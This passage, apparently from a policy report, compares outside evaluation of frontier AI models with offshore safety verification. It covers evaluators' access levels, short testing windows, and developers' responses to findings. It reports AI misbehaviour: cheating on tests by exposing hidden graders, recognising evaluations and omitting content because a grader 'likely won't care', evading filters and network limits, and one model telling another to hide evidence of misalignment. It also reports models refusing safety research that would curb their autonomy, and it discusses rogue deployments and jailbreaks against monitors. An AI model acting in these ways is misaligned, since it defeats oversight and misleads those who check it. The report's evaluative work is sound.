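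| Filters, access controls and security keep the risk from known chemical and biological weapons low | None reported for this model | Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws |
| The model's hacking abilities fall short of those of Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model | Yes | The UK AI Security Institute set it loose on three simulated networks |
| Filters block harmful hacking requests | Yes | Three firms tried to get past them |
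| The model resists prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page hijack an agent | Indirect | Anthropic used a benchmark and an attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan |
| The model does not dramatically speed up AI research | None reported | Anthropic relied on its staff's experience and on internal measures that it publishes only in part |
| The risk of serious harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions is very low | Partial | The UK institute tested for sabotage of safety research |
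| Monitoring of internal use catches misbehaviour | None reported for this model | Anthropic reviewed the results itself |
| The model responds safely on child safety, self-harm and elections | None reported | Anthropic's experts and grading models judged the answers |

Outside bodies ran their own tests on three of the nine. They supplied tests, tools or grading for two more. The card contains no outside work on Opus 5 for the other four.

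The biological claim shows why it matters who draws the conclusion as well as who writes the test. Anthropic skipped attacks by experts and trials with human participants because it judged Opus 5 no more dangerous than Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but Anthropic ranked it lower, mainly because it tended to get stuck checking its own work. The card describes an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run such experiments at scale, and three runs are weak evidence about weapons development. An outside biologist might have accepted Anthropic's reasoning,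 but the card contains no outside review of it.

Anthropic and the UK institute got different results when they compared the hacking abilities of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's tests put Opus 5 well behind at turning software flaws into working attacks. In a test on the Firefox browser, for example, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 221. The UK institute had the models attack simulated company networks and found them similarly capable. Opus 5 completed one network attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. Both results can be right because the tests measure different skills, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's tests would have underestimated what Opus 5 could do once inside a poorly secured network. Anthropic printed the institute's findings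 word for word, including the warning that the simulated networks had no active defenders.

The testing of the hacking filters comes closest to offshore verification, because outsiders attacked the safeguard itself. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on it and completed one of the example tasks with prompts tailored to that task. 10a Labs found no way past the filters in about 16 hours. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and completed none. But the testing had no performance standard, which an offshore duty holder must choose before the verifier watches the test. Anthropic grades jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) by severity and says it has found none in the critical class. Otherwise it compares the filters with those on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. The filters would have failed a standard that no expert should complete any task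 within 100 hours, but passed one that allowed narrow successes and ruled out only a general technique.

Anthropic asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to check for omissions by comparing a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. According to the review, the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and understated how often it made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and plans to cover groups of agents in future. This was a useful check, and few companies would publish the result. But it would not count as independent under British offshore law, because Anthropic made the model, supplied the records and gave the instructions.

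### Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how hard it has become to measure even capability. As with GPT-5, METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon. To estimate a horizon, it fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long it takes the model. A model with a ten-hour horizon would be expected to fail about half of ten-hour tasks, and may finish the others in minutes.

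The choice of a 50% success rate makes a large difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. A company that wanted to hand over work without checking it would care more about the 80% figure, but the 50% figure is more useful for estimating the most harm a model might do, because an attacker can often try again.

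In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide but usable range of 75 to 350 minutes. The measurement broke down for Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some cases Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another case it extracted concealed source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

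| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the tasks' reliable range |

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, and the model's horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is well above 20 hours. If the tester excludes the five dishonest runs, the rate is three out of five, or 60%, but this discards half the evidence. This last problem was severe for METR, because excluding Sol's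 cheating removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Each method has reasonable arguments for it. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, which supports counting it as a failure. But it might have cheated because that was easier, even though it could have solved the task honestly. Finding a hidden flaw in a test is also a skill, one that could be dangerous in a model trying to get past a company's controls.

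METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not far beyond other leading models. METR's main conclusion about capability therefore depended partly on the developer's own figures, which outside testing is supposed to make less necessary.

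METR took some comfort that Sol cheated openly enough for people to notice, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. Fewer clogged nozzles in an offshore deluge test are a better result, but a fall in a model's detected cheating could mean either that training has worked or that the cheating has become harder to see. METR argued that ordinary testing before release cannot show an evaluator which has happened, because telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

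### Sabotage tests and models that recognise them

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined what models would do, rather than what they could do. It tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

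Another AI model ran each test, playing the human user and inventing the results of any commands the tested model issued. If the tested model refused to continue or said it suspected a test, the model running the session could return to an earlier point and try a different approach. The institute built the scenarios from four ingredients: the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the research would alter the tested model, and whether a user was present. In one scenario, a model working alone has to write training data that will make its successor less inclined to preserve itself, and it could sabotage the project by secretly writing bad data.

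A grading model flagged some runs as sabotage, but people checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce models' autonomy. Open refusals inconvenience safety researchers but are far less dangerous than pretending to help.

Evaluation awareness makes the clean result harder to interpret, and the institute measured it in two ways. First, it counted how often models suggested, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. Second, the institute showed models pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one from its own staff's real use of Anthropic's coding tool, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the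 time on ordinary coding work, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did better on the sabotage scenarios because real users rarely ask for anything so sensitive.

Souly and colleagues have a partial answer to this problem. If the subject of a task is what makes a model suspicious, the model should be just as suspicious when a real user gives it the same task, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. But that reasoning fails if the model notices other clues in the test that would be missing in real use. The institute also accepts that a model might wait to sabotage research until it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught.

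By July 2026 the gap between how often models mention tests and how well they can recognise them had become clearer. In the institute's results in the Opus 5 card, the model mentioned a possible test in 9.8% of runs in the main scenarios. But when asked to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same questions. In other runs, the institute started Opus 5 partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it would continue. It continued in 2 of 1,482 samples (about 0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 may well be better behaved, but the model with the best score was also the best at recognising the test, and the institute warned that it could not be confident the result would hold in real use.

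A model can also take account of a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined one such case with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Opus 5 was checking expenses, and nobody had mentioned grading. It noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would include a note about the overlap. The tool's translation at that point included "the grader likely won't care", and the final answer left out the note. These translations are imperfect, and this is one example from an early checkpoint, but an evaluator who had only the written reasoning would have had no sign that the model was thinking about a grader.

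Offshore verification has no close counterpart to this problem. A fire pump delivers the same flow whether or not a verifier is watching. People can tidy up before an inspection or falsify a record, but a verifier can compare the records with the equipment. The nearest industrial parallel is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which engineers deliberately programmed to detect emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Investigators could eventually find that programming in the code, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it and without any line of code that reveals it.

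### What each level of access can establish

How far an evaluator can deal with these problems depends on what the developer lets it see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to work. They describe three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. The table separates the kinds of access that matter most in practice.

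| What the evaluator has | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers only | That a model can do something, once it has done it; that someone can get past a filter | Whether a failure means inability, refusal or concealment |
| The model's raw reasoning as well | Whether it refused, cheated or voiced suspicion of a test | Whether the reasoning reflects what the model actually computed |
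| Internal documents and answers from staff | How the company uses and monitors the model, and whether its safety argument follows from its evidence | Whether the documents are complete and accurate |
| The model's weights or internal activity | Whether retraining brings out hidden abilities, and whether internal activity matches the written reasoning | How to interpret that activity, and how the company uses the model |

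An evaluator with black-box access learns more from finding a dangerous answer than from failing to find one. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer each time someone asks. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing it. An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly. With millions of users, the model could give that answer every day, even though an evaluator with black-box access would probably miss it.

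Access to raw reasoning has become more common, but it still varies by developer. METR had it for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the final checkpoint, a version without the usual guardrails, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about the model. In the UK case study, the institute could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models and look for hidden motives there, but it could not read GPT-5's and had to judge that model mostly by its actions.

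Evaluators who receive a developer's documents can examine its argument as well as its model. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In a separate review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, a problem it could not have found by querying the model.

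The levels are not strictly cumulative. Outsiders can learn a great deal about DeepSeek's open models by retraining them and studying their internal activity. But the weights contain nothing about how DeepSeek monitors its own use of AI or decides when a model is ready, so evaluators would also need company documents to assess those practices.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators are also targets. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, including temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and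 interfaces that allow deep tests without handing over the weights. They expect these measures to deal with most of the risk, but say some newer privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for wide use.

The researchers also map three overall levels of access onto the wording of the EU Code. On their reading, black-box access with minimal information meets the Code's lowest standard of "best practice", and might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. They would reserve white-box access for large jumps in ability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. The AI Office need not share this interpretation, but if it did, a developer could satisfy the Code for some models by giving evaluators little more than a private version of what customers get.

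### Examining a company instead of a model

Some risks depend less on a model than on what its developer does with it. A model that can write and run code is more dangerous in a company that gives it wide access and rarely checks it. METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI therefore examined the companies as well as their models. METR assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", its term for agents running without human knowledge or permission, by asking whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

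METR judged means by testing each company's most capable internal model or models at the time on four METR benchmarks and two others. It also set eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. The companies told METR how they used agents in their own work.

To assess motive, METR looked mainly at what agents had already done. It collected incidents from system cards and other public documents, from private reports by the companies, and from cheating in its own tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it gave little weight to tests of models' inclinations in artificial scenarios, the method the UK institute used. Real incidents avoid much of the problem of evaluation awareness, but METR could count only misbehaviour that somebody had noticed, so a company with poor monitoring might have fewer incidents to report than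 a careful one.

To judge opportunity, METR asked how the companies monitored their agents and whether models could do difficult work without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. It also used the results of the three-week exercise in which one of its employees attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems from inside the company.

METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against a company's efforts to find and shut it down. An evaluator could not have reached this conclusion by testing a single model before release, because the risk depends on the company's monitoring and internal use as well as the model's ability. METR considers assessments of whole companies much more promising for this kind of risk, and carried out a second exercise between August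 and October. It has an interest in promoting a method it developed, but the argument is sound, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months without releasing it, and a test tied to public release would miss that period.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the same case in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that risk comes from the combination of a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so a rigorous test of one part can give a false impression of the whole. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do this. Several contributors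 work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from wider auditing.

Offshore verification covers only equipment and software. METR went further in one respect by examining how four companies supervised their AI agents, which is partly a question of management. But its report covered only one kind of catastrophe and left out misuse by customers, while an offshore verifier considers every way an installation could cause a major accident.

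Tests of monitoring systems resemble offshore verification because they examine a working safeguard where the company uses it, much as a verifier tests a gas detector. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attacked the company's internal system for catching misaligned agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. But such exercises have taken place at only two companies, and they depend on an invitation.

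### Which risks outsiders cover

Outside evaluators cover hacking best. The UK institute tests models on whole simulated networks, specialist firms attack the filters, and academics and companies such as Irregular build benchmarks that developers can run themselves. Success is also easy to check by whether the agent obtained a secret file. METR gives similar attention to long software tasks and to the risk that agents will escape their company's control, and the UK institute also tests for sabotage.

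Evaluators give biological weapons a fair amount of attention, but much of the testing is indirect. SecureBio and other specialists have written demanding tests, which developers often run and interpret on their own. A model can do well on a written virology test without being much help to someone in a laboratory. Trials with human participants would better measure that help, but they are slow and expensive, and Anthropic did not run any for Opus 5. It also did not have experts run dedicated tests for chemical weapons risks.

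Manipulation gets much less outside scrutiny, although the EU Code names it as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. For Opus 5, Anthropic simulated two political influence campaigns on social media, using a version of the model with most of its training against harmful requests removed. That version scored 23.5 out of 32 for a campaign to discourage voters and 26 for one to inflame social divisions. Anthropic judged that the model would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign. The card includes no outside test of this. The Code would require one unless an exemption applied, but any explanation for omitting it would be in the confidential report to the AI Office.

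Harm that builds up over many conversations is another gap. The large evaluators concentrate on catastrophes, and none of the four described in this report makes this kind of harm a main part of its work. Brundage and colleagues list addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout in 69% of cases without extra instructions and in 90% with the instructions Anthropic uses in its consumer app, each with a margin of error of nine percentage points. The tests followed Anthropic's own specifications, and another Claude model played the user. Many outside developers build products on the version without those instructions, so an independent test by clinicians would be valuable.

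Outsiders also see little of the security protecting a model's weights from theft, or of how a company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read governance records and interview staff to find out, for example, whether managers overruled a warning before a release. An offshore verifier would not investigate that either, but HSE's inspectors can, and the European Commission can demand such records from AI developers.

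## When the examination happens and how long it lasts

An offshore verifier starts work while the installation is still being designed, whereas outside evaluators usually first see an AI model days or weeks before its release. A late start affects which version of the model they test, how thoroughly they can test it, and whether the developer has time to act on what they find.

### The offshore calendar

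*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* set a deadline for each stage of an installation's life. The regulator can shorten most of the notice periods in the table.

| Stage | What must happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a production installation | The duty holder completes the list of critical elements and the verification scheme | Before the design is complete |
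| Design of a production installation | The operator sends the regulator a design notification | Early enough to use any comments the regulator makes within three months |
| Start of production | The regulator accepts the safety case | The operator submits it at least six months before |
| Arrival of a mobile rig | The regulator accepts the safety case | The owner submits it at least three months before |
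| Material change to the safety case | The verifier comments and the regulator accepts the revision | The duty holder submits it at least three months before, or six weeks for work combined with another installation |
| Routine review | The duty holder reviews the whole safety case | At least every five years, with a summary to the regulator within 28 days |
| Dismantling of a fixed installation | The regulator accepts a revised safety case | The operator submits it at least three months before |

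The six-month and three-month periods give the regulator time to read the safety case. The regulations set no minimum period for the verifier's own work, so the six months is not comparable to the three weeks an AI evaluator gets. The verifier's advantage is that it can object to a drawing before construction begins and re-examine the same equipment, such as a fire pump, for as long as the platform stands.

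Regulation 2(5) also defines when production starts. An installation is operating from the first drilling that may release petroleum from beneath the seabed, or from the first time petroleum comes aboard through a pipeline or well, whichever is earlier. The regulator must therefore accept the safety case before the main hazard is present, regardless of when the operator starts selling oil.

### Access periods in 2025 and 2026

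The EU Code gives 20 business days (four weeks) as an example of enough time for most evaluations, and the AEF-1 standard describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems.

The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. In the table below, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and the UK AI Security Institute's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 come directly from Anthropic's system cards. The rest come from miclchen's quotations of system cards and METR reports.

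The table uses a five-day working week and ignores public holidays. For example, the UK institute began testing Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025 and took eight days. Eight consecutive days from a Thursday include one weekend, leaving six working days, and 6 ÷ 20 = 30%.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated period | Working days | Share of 20 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | 5 | 25% | miclchen |
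| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 | 25% | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 | 50% to 75% | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work | 15 | 75% | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | Access from 7 days before release | At most 5 | At most 25% | miclchen |
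| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of work | 10 | 50% | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days of testing | 6 | 30% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window, with at least 2 to 3 days of testing | 5 | 25% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days of testing | 3 | 15% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | 5 | 25% | miclchen |
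| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | 30% | miclchen |

In eight of the eleven cases, the evaluator had at most six of the 20 days. The two accounts of o3 and o4-mini agree if OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them.

The assessment of GPT-5 came closest to the norm. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 28 days before the release on 7 August, which left 20 working days. METR's work took three of those four weeks. The voluntary federal framework would allow the government up to 30 days of access, or 20 to 22 working days.

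These figures do not show what is typical across the industry, because many developers and evaluators disclose no period. METR (2026) listed the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the documents that OpenAI supplied for its June evaluation, but gave no dates of access. The figures also measure different things, since an evaluator may have access for a week but test for only three days. The models in the first three rows of the table came out before the Code existed.

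Longer access is possible. OpenAI gave its red teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, access to versions of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before the model's release on 13 May.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an evaluation that ran out of time. Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday, eight working days before Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest.

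In preliminary tests, Apollo found no extreme misalignment. But the model often said it thought it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have been a response to the test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. Apollo co-wrote a summary, published by Anthropic, that warned readers not to treat the work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

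The UK institute finished its tests of the same model, Opus 4.6, in three working days. It found no sabotage of safety research, and the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. However, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time when asked to pick the test from a pair of conversations, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. When shown a single test conversation, Opus 4.6 recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

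Apollo and the institute used different tests, which may explain why one saw the model express suspicion often and the other rarely. The institute had built its scenarios for earlier models, so it could rerun them immediately. A testing window of a few days favours evaluators who already have tests, even when the model's behaviour requires new ones.

Apollo was right to withhold a verdict it could not support, but as a result Opus 4.6 was released without a finding from the evaluator that specialises in scheming. Anthropic did not disclose in its system card whether Apollo asked for more time or whether Anthropic offered it. Anthropic wrote that it remained interested in further testing with Apollo, but did not commit to completing this assessment after release. An offshore verifier with unfinished work, by contrast, would keep working under the verification scheme.

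### What a short window does to the results

Evaluators need time for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. They adjust its instructions, give it suitable tools and study its failed attempts to see whether the model or the test caused the failure. Without this work, a low score may reflect a poor test rather than the model's limits.

Anthropic had this problem with one of its own tests of Opus 4.6. The test was meant to measure whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it before release. Anthropic judged that the test clearly did not bring out the model's full ability, and it had no replacement ready. If a developer with full access to its own model can get a result it does not trust, an outsider with three working days may not notice that anything is wrong.

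Some tests cannot fit into such a window. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, or equivalent expertise, four days each to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high on average, just under the twofold increase Anthropic had set in advance as an important warning sign. One session of this trial lasted longer than the UK institute's entire test of Opus 4.6, not counting the time needed to recruit participants and grade their work.

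Because such trials take so long, Anthropic ran this one on an earlier version of Opus 4.5 with its safeguards removed. It then used quicker automated tests to check that the released model had similar abilities. That is a reasonable way to gain time, but it relies on the automated tests detecting any difference that matters.

The UK institute also tested early versions of both Opus models. Anthropic reported that the released Opus 4.5 unnecessarily refused requests somewhat less often than the version the institute had tested, and mentioned being evaluated somewhat more often. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage and expected that the institute would still find no sabotage. With Opus 4.6, the institute later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. This is stronger evidence because readers do not have to rely on the developer's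 claim that the two versions are alike.

Short windows also leave developers little time to respond. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on Friday 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model the following Thursday, leaving three full working days. METR sent its preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on Friday 14 November, and OpenAI released that model on Wednesday 19 November, leaving two full working days. If the UK institute's eight days on Opus 4.5 ran consecutively, they ended on a Thursday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday, leaving one full working day. A developer might tighten a filter in that time, but it could hardly retrain a model and have outsiders test it again.

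A worrying result may need follow-up that continues after release. A biosecurity expert who questioned Opus 4.5 for two days found that, unlike earlier models, it produced some credible and creative ideas for more dangerous biological threats. Anthropic treated this as a preliminary warning and planned further tests. The two-day exercise alone could not settle whether the model needed stronger safeguards, but Anthropic judged from its evidence as a whole that it did not.

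### Why release is a poor trigger

Even a much longer test before release would start too late for some risks. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers.

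METR also pointed out that some of these dangers are harder to reverse than others. A company can close access to a model to end misuse by the public, and stop internal use to end misuse by its staff. But thieves can target a trained model's weights for as long as the weights exist. METR therefore asked developers to forecast what their next models could do, to secure the weights before training stronger ones, and at the very least to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It still considered testing before release necessary, since such testing can prevent harm by customers.

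Incidents in 2026 support METR's concern about internal use. Anthropic monitored its own use of Claude Opus 5 before release and found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. OpenAI's incident reports on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it shared with METR, included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

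In both cases the developer was watching and found the behaviour, which is reassuring. But an evaluator who arrives a week before release is too late to prevent anything that happens during internal use. The offshore rule requires the examination before petroleum is on board. Applied to AI, it would require the examination before staff give a model wide access to the company's systems.

In a progress report for September to November 2025, METR proposed periodic assessments of each company's risk of losing control of its AI, which it planned to combine into a public assessment of the industry. Its two company-wide exercises in 2026 followed from that plan.

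If evaluators examine models on a fixed schedule, they don't have to finish before a launch, and they can include models that a company uses but has not released. They can also reconsider their conclusions after a model's release. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it rated the overall alignment risk from its models as very low. In its August risk report, it raised the rating to low. Anthropic explained in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

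With periodic assessment, a model that enters use soon after one assessment can go unexamined until the next. METR's two exercises were more than four months apart, and Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in between. Offshore law avoids this gap by requiring a review at least every five years and a new examination after any material change. Five years would be far too long for AI, but the combination would work with a shorter interval. Wide internal use of a new model could then trigger an examination before the next scheduled one.

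### Examination after release

Some outside assessment already continues after release, though mostly because evaluators choose to do it. METR measures the time horizons of models on the market, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay the results or lead it to skip some releases. Evaluators can also review a developer's safety argument once it is public. METR published its review of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026, five weeks after the model's release.

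The extra time can change an evaluator's mind. METR found in May that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. By then, METR also had evidence gathered since the release, including its own tests, which indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in some key areas. The review came three months after the public began using the model. The report's conclusion may well have been right all along, but the case for it was too weak when the model was released.

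Developers also update models after release, which can make an earlier examination out of date. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the UK institute tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview about a month after Anthropic launched the model, which the company considered too powerful for general release. The checkpoint completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Anyone relying on the tests from launch would have underestimated the version then in use.

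The institute could run these tests because Anthropic gave it the new checkpoint, whereas an offshore duty holder must refer any material change to its verifier. The EU Code also requires a new assessment before some updates, but the developer initially decides whether a change is serious enough to require one.

Re-examining every small update would waste evaluators' time, so someone has to judge which updates matter. The offshore regulations, for example, treat moving a production installation to a new location as a material change to the safety case, but not work on a well. METR made a comparable judgement about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, partly because nothing critical to risk had changed in the model's design, what it could act on, or the incentives it was trained on. Developers and evaluators could use these criteria to decide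 which updates need a new examination, provided that the evaluator has enough information about the update to apply them.

### The reasons for short windows

Developers seldom explain why they allow a particular number of days, but their documents and release schedules suggest several reasons. One is that the final model exists only shortly before release, so nobody can test it for long. Earlier versions can be tested sooner. Anthropic generally tests several during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The final model's late arrival is therefore a reason to bring outside evaluators in earlier, so that they can run slow experiments on early versions and a short check on the last one.

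A developer may also argue that a new model is too similar to its predecessor to need a full examination. Anthropic sometimes omits expensive work, such as trials with human participants, when a model doesn't advance what AI can do. This can be sensible, and METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after a longer evaluation of the similar GPT-5. But similar abilities don't guarantee that old tests will still work. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, yet it showed enough suspicion of Apollo's tests that new experiments were needed.

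Concerns about competition and the pace of releases are harder to answer. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and the one for Opus 5 on 24 July, 57 days later. If the company had waited 28 days after finishing each model for outsiders to test it, testing would have taken almost half of that interval. Customers would also have waited longer for a better product, and rivals might have released theirs first.

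But outside evaluators can test a model alongside the developer's own safety teams, as METR did for GPT-5, while the company continues preparing the release. Delay becomes likely only if the tests find something serious, and then it may be justified. A company that allows more time for testing than a rival might still fall behind, which is an argument for a minimum period for every developer.

The shortage of evaluators is a stronger reason. Suppose two developers each release a model every two months, and one team examines each one for 20 working days. Twelve models a year would take 240 working days, nearly a working year, leaving almost no time to build new tests or assess how the companies use AI internally. Longer access would be of little use to a team with no free staff. A minimum period would therefore require more evaluators, or an agreement among existing ones to divide the work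 by risk, so that one team tests for biological weapons while another tests for sabotage.

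## What happens to the findings

Offshore law requires a duty holder to act on its verifier's report, record what it did, and consider the verifier's findings and any reservations before telling the regulator that its critical elements are suitable. No British or American law requires an AI developer to treat an evaluator's findings this way, and the EU Code does not require developers to answer each finding. In several cases, though, evaluators and developers have published enough for outsiders to follow a finding from the evaluator's report to the developer's response.

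### OpenAI and METR's 17 recommendations

Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that attackers could retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. Outside advice was therefore most valuable before the release.

OpenAI planned to retrain the model as a malicious user might, to see whether it would reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. It first asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method. METR (2025) published a summary of its advice and OpenAI's response that October. METR's reviewers had read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI had retrained in the same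 way. They then questioned OpenAI's researchers. They did not assess the new model's overall abilities or consider whether OpenAI should release it.

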